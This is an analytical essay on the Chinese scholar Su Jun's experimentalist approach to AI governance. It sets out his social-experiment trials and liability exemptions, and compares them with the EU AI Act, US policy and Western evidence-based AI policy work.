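In 2019, Su and Huang wrote that China must balance a market-led design of institutions, which accepts risk, with a society-led design, which seeks safety. They argued that China needed both because it had nearly 1.4 billion people, a huge market for AI, and an economy and society going through a difficult transition. The continuing assessment they called for would show the government when problems required new rules on data, responsibility for algorithms or technical standards.

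They give no examples, so suppose that hospitals start using an AI system to look for tumours in scans. Under a market-led design, the company could train the system on patient records and sell it quickly. If the system then missed more tumours in women than in men, the government could require training data that represents both. It could also decide whether the hospital or the company is responsible for a missed tumour, and set a minimum detection rate for all such systems. The rules would tighten only where harm had appeared.

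The formula does not settle who has to prove that a system is safe or harmful. If the government favours risk, a company can sell its system until someone shows that it does harm, whereas if the government favours safety, the company must first show that the system is safe. The choice matters most when a product is new and there is little evidence about it, and Su and Huang do not explain how to choose.

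Su's later work leans towards development. The 2026 book argues for governance that serves the public interest as far as possible without affecting the overall pace of AI development. Read strictly, this would rule out a general slowdown even if nothing else could protect the public. In the UN speech of June 2025, Su spoke of misinformation, polarisation and threats to privacy, then said that "technology innovation is the one and only selection", according to Digital Watch's transcript. The innovation process Su went on to describe runs from basic research through generic technology and demonstration to deployment, with no stage at which a government might decide not to deploy.

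### Why orders and declarations may fail

In 2019 Su and Huang expected the government to make the adjustments. By the time of the 2026 book, Su's group doubted that it could do so in the usual way. A bureaucracy depends partly on some people knowing things that others do not, and data networks spread that knowledge more widely. The group therefore thinks hierarchies led by elites and technocrats may stop working. It also expects command-and-control tools, with which a government orders or forbids conduct and punishes breaches, to fail.

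The group is also sceptical of the "declarations", "consensus" and "initiatives" that organisations and experts produce by simply extending old thinking, because these have little binding force. Xue Lan (薛澜), a colleague of Su's at Tsinghua who chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance, cited a count of more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles in a 2022 article. Xue found them so alike that a global consensus seemed possible. Even so, getting anyone to follow such principles is much harder than agreeing on them.

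The criticism also applies to some of the group's own work. Its 2019 call for social experiments was an "initiative" (倡议), the same word the book uses, and the 2025 guide to standards is voluntary. Ministries nevertheless took up social experiments within months. A non-binding text can be useful when a government already wants something similar.

The argument about orders is weaker. China already uses orders against some of the harms that worry Su. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the education ministry's newsletter reprints in part, forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The book's opening argument includes no example of an AI rule that failed, though Su's methods could help test whether such rules work. The group also believes that a few technology giants are gaining power, which may make orders easier to enforce, since a regulator can inspect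 a few large companies more easily than millions of users.

### Rules that grow from local trials

The group's alternative is experimentalist governance, in which people act, review the results and adjust. In the 2026 book, the authors imagine ordinary people as well as elites, from China's Loess Plateau to the deserts of Africa, making countless "grassroots" attempts to find the boundary between human and machine intelligence. Workable rules would emerge from these attempts. The authors call this approach the only feasible way to deal with such great uncertainty. Su had said the same of innovation in the 2025 speech, and the two claims are consistent only if deploying AI is itself part of the experiment.

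The authors trace social experiments to the pragmatism of John Dewey and other philosophers. As Xu explains, pragmatists judge an idea by whether it solves a real problem, and they expect the answer to depend on the circumstances. On this view, a policy is a kind of hypothesis, which a government should drop if it does not work.

Xu also cites Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who developed the best-known modern version of experimentalist governance. In it, a central authority sets broad goals and ways to measure progress. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way and compare results, and everyone then revises the goals and methods. Sabel and Zeitlin developed the theory largely by studying the European Union, so the approach Su prefers to old-fashioned government has both American and European roots.

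It is less clear how grassroots China's version is. Ministries chose the 92 experimental bases, yet Su told the UN in 2025 that the stories in the collection of Chinese cases were "created by ordinary people", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Both can be true, because people who use a technology every day will learn things about it that no ministry knows. Herders who use electronic fences are one example. At a UN forum in October 2023, a speaker who was almost certainly Su described how these fences and automatic feeding had changed life on China's grasslands, according to the captions of IGF's *Open Forum #30 Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism* (2023).

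But using a technology is different from making the rules for it. Sabel and Zeitlin also give the centre a role, so the ministries' choice of bases is not a decisive objection. A better test is whether the herders could reject the fence, and whether their reasons could change a national rule. Xu acknowledges that companies hold the data and may hide risks, while researchers and the public have little say in decisions. Xu also accepts that trials involving only leading companies can miss the needs of small firms and vulnerable people, yet wants companies to take the leading role. Until there is evidence that ordinary participants can change the rules, it is more accurate to call these trials "local" than "grassroots".

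Xue's "agile governance" (敏捷治理) is a related idea, and the 2026 book cites Xue's work on it. In an interview with Kuo in *Agile Governance*, Xue argues that regulators must move fast, accept incomplete rules and stop treating companies as enemies. Su, by contrast, mainly wants to learn how AI affects people, which usually takes longer.

### Harm that is severe the first time

Trial and error works when people can survive the errors and undo them. A city that refuses someone a benefit by mistake can pay it later, but nobody can undo a fatal crash. Starting small does not help if the harm can spread beyond the trial, as it could once a company has released a dangerous model for anyone to copy. The 2026 book itself warns that AI may raise the risk of nuclear war, which governments cannot study by trial and error.

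Xu proposes limits for such cases. Before a trial, the organisers would set areas where experiments are banned, have experts grade the risks, and prepare a response to each grade. They would test high-risk uses on a small scale and expand only once the risks were under control. They would change the system after an ordinary warning and end the trial after a severe one.

Self-driving cars show how this can work. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two models that can drive themselves under certain conditions. The approval covers only specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing, and it limits the cars' speed. A crash could still kill someone, but a software fault would not endanger people across the whole country at once.

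To qualify for the exemptions from liability that Xu proposes, a company would have to report the possible harms in advance, carry out the agreed precautions, send the government regular data and accept outside supervision. A company that was only testing whether a technology worked would not be liable for unexpected technical faults if it had followed its plan and stayed within the safety limits. In a trial of wider use, the exemption would cover only minor harm from the technology's inherent limits. Companies would still be liable for serious harm that they caused deliberately or through gross negligence. This leaves a gap, because an early technical test could follow its plan exactly and still badly injure someone.

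Stopping a trial also requires someone to notice the harm, and Xu accepts that some of AI's harms may not be fully visible for many years. Experimentalist governance needs forbidden areas, permits and forced stops, which are command-and-control tools of the kind that Su's group expects to fail. It is more convincing as a way to work out detailed rules within limits that the government enforces.

### Su on the West, and the "Chinese plan"

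Su's known remarks on Western AI policy are few. The main passage is in the 2019 article, where Su and Huang list two American policy documents, a Japanese science and technology plan, a British report and a French strategy. They write that countries take different attitudes to AI but all pay close attention to its effects on society and how to govern them. They do not describe the differences or say which approach is best. The American documents date from 2016, and most of the list is plans and reports, so the passage shows little about what Su thinks of Western regulation.

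Su has made no known explicit remark on the EU's AI Act or recent American policy, and the 2023 and 2025 speeches mention neither. The 2026 book attacks declarations and commands without naming a target. This criticism could be aimed at the West, but it could also be aimed at China, which has issued many of both.

Xue was more direct in the 2022 article, accusing the United States and other Western countries of trying to decouple from China in AI governance and divide countries by ideology. Su and Huang had been more hopeful in 2019, predicting that an international system including some of the major powers would soon take shape.

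Su and Huang wanted China to lead the new wave of AI and to develop a "Chinese plan" (中国方案) for governing it globally. But they also wrote that AI's effects would cross borders, so countries would need shared standards and rules, a global body to coordinate them, and a debate about their different values. These aims are compatible if China brings its findings to that debate and accepts that other countries may reject them, but not if the plan is a finished model for export, which would also be hard to reconcile with experimentalism. A trial in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, may reveal a problem that other places should look for, but it cannot show that the same solution will work in another country.

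### How the EU and the United States differ

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is largely the kind of regulation Su's group expects to fail. Guo Rongjin (郭戎晉), in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, explains that the Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The legal duties grow with the risk. The Act bans uses in the "unacceptable" class and backs its rules with large fines.

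Suppose a welfare office wants to use AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The EU's AI Act treats this as high-risk, so the supplier must test and document the system and make human oversight possible before the office uses it. Under Su's approach, a few offices would try the system first, and the government would write detailed rules afterwards. The European approach gives the first applicants more protection, but Su's is more likely to reveal a harm that lawmakers did not foresee.

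The EU also learns by trial, so the contrast is not absolute. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗？*, point out that the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. (Su Kezhen and Su Jun are different scholars.) Sandboxes are also Xu's main example of experimentalist governance, and Xu's description draws on an earlier study of the European version. The EU also revises its plans, as when the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

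Chinese critics have a reasonable objection to fixed risk classes. Xu argues that general-purpose AI does not fit them well, since the same chatbot might write a birthday poem and advise someone to stop taking a medicine. But Xu's plan also depends on experts grading risks in advance, so experimentation does not avoid the problem.

The United States leaves more to companies. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) liken its government to a night watchman, the EU's to a controlling parent, and those of China and Britain to a partner. These labels favour China, but they also show that Western governments don't share a single approach. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. States have written their own rules, and in 2026 Kuo still described American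 regulation as a patchwork.

Light regulation also leads to a kind of experiment, in which companies release a product to the whole country and see what happens. But outside fields such as medicine, often no one is required to measure the results, and no comparison group remains once everyone has the product. Su's approach would improve on this, provided that researchers published their findings.

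Other countries also run public trials. At the 2023 forum, the geographer Simon Marvin described how Japan suspends some planning and employment rules in special zones so that companies can try out robots. In San Francisco, some residents were so unhappy about robots in the streets that people attacked the machines. Marvin called inventing regulation while companies test their systems "highly problematic". His objection also applies to Su's approach, because people in the first trials live under unfinished rules.

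### Evidence-based policy in the West

Su's call for evidence has close Western counterparts. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence should inform AI policy, but warns that this is "far from inevitable" because policymaking is messy. It also argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Its twenty authors include the prominent AI researchers Li Fei-Fei, Arvind Narayanan and Dawn Song. Su and Huang had made a similar case more than five years earlier.

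Some of the same people also wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for a working group that advised the state's governor. Three months later, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. Governments need the evidence this produces about companies and their models, as well as the evidence social experiments produce about the people who live with AI, such as pupils or benefit applicants.

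Any government that asks for evidence before regulating can use the request to delay. Tobacco companies spent decades demanding more proof that smoking caused disease. The risk is greater in Su's approach if governance must not affect the pace of AI development, because companies can then expand while researchers are still collecting data. A government could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would stop a project and making the company pay for the study.

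China may soon have to decide how much of this to put into law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in a Hong Kong journal, reports that China has committed to drafting AI legislation. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", which is close to Su's method. Su has no known published position on what the law should contain.
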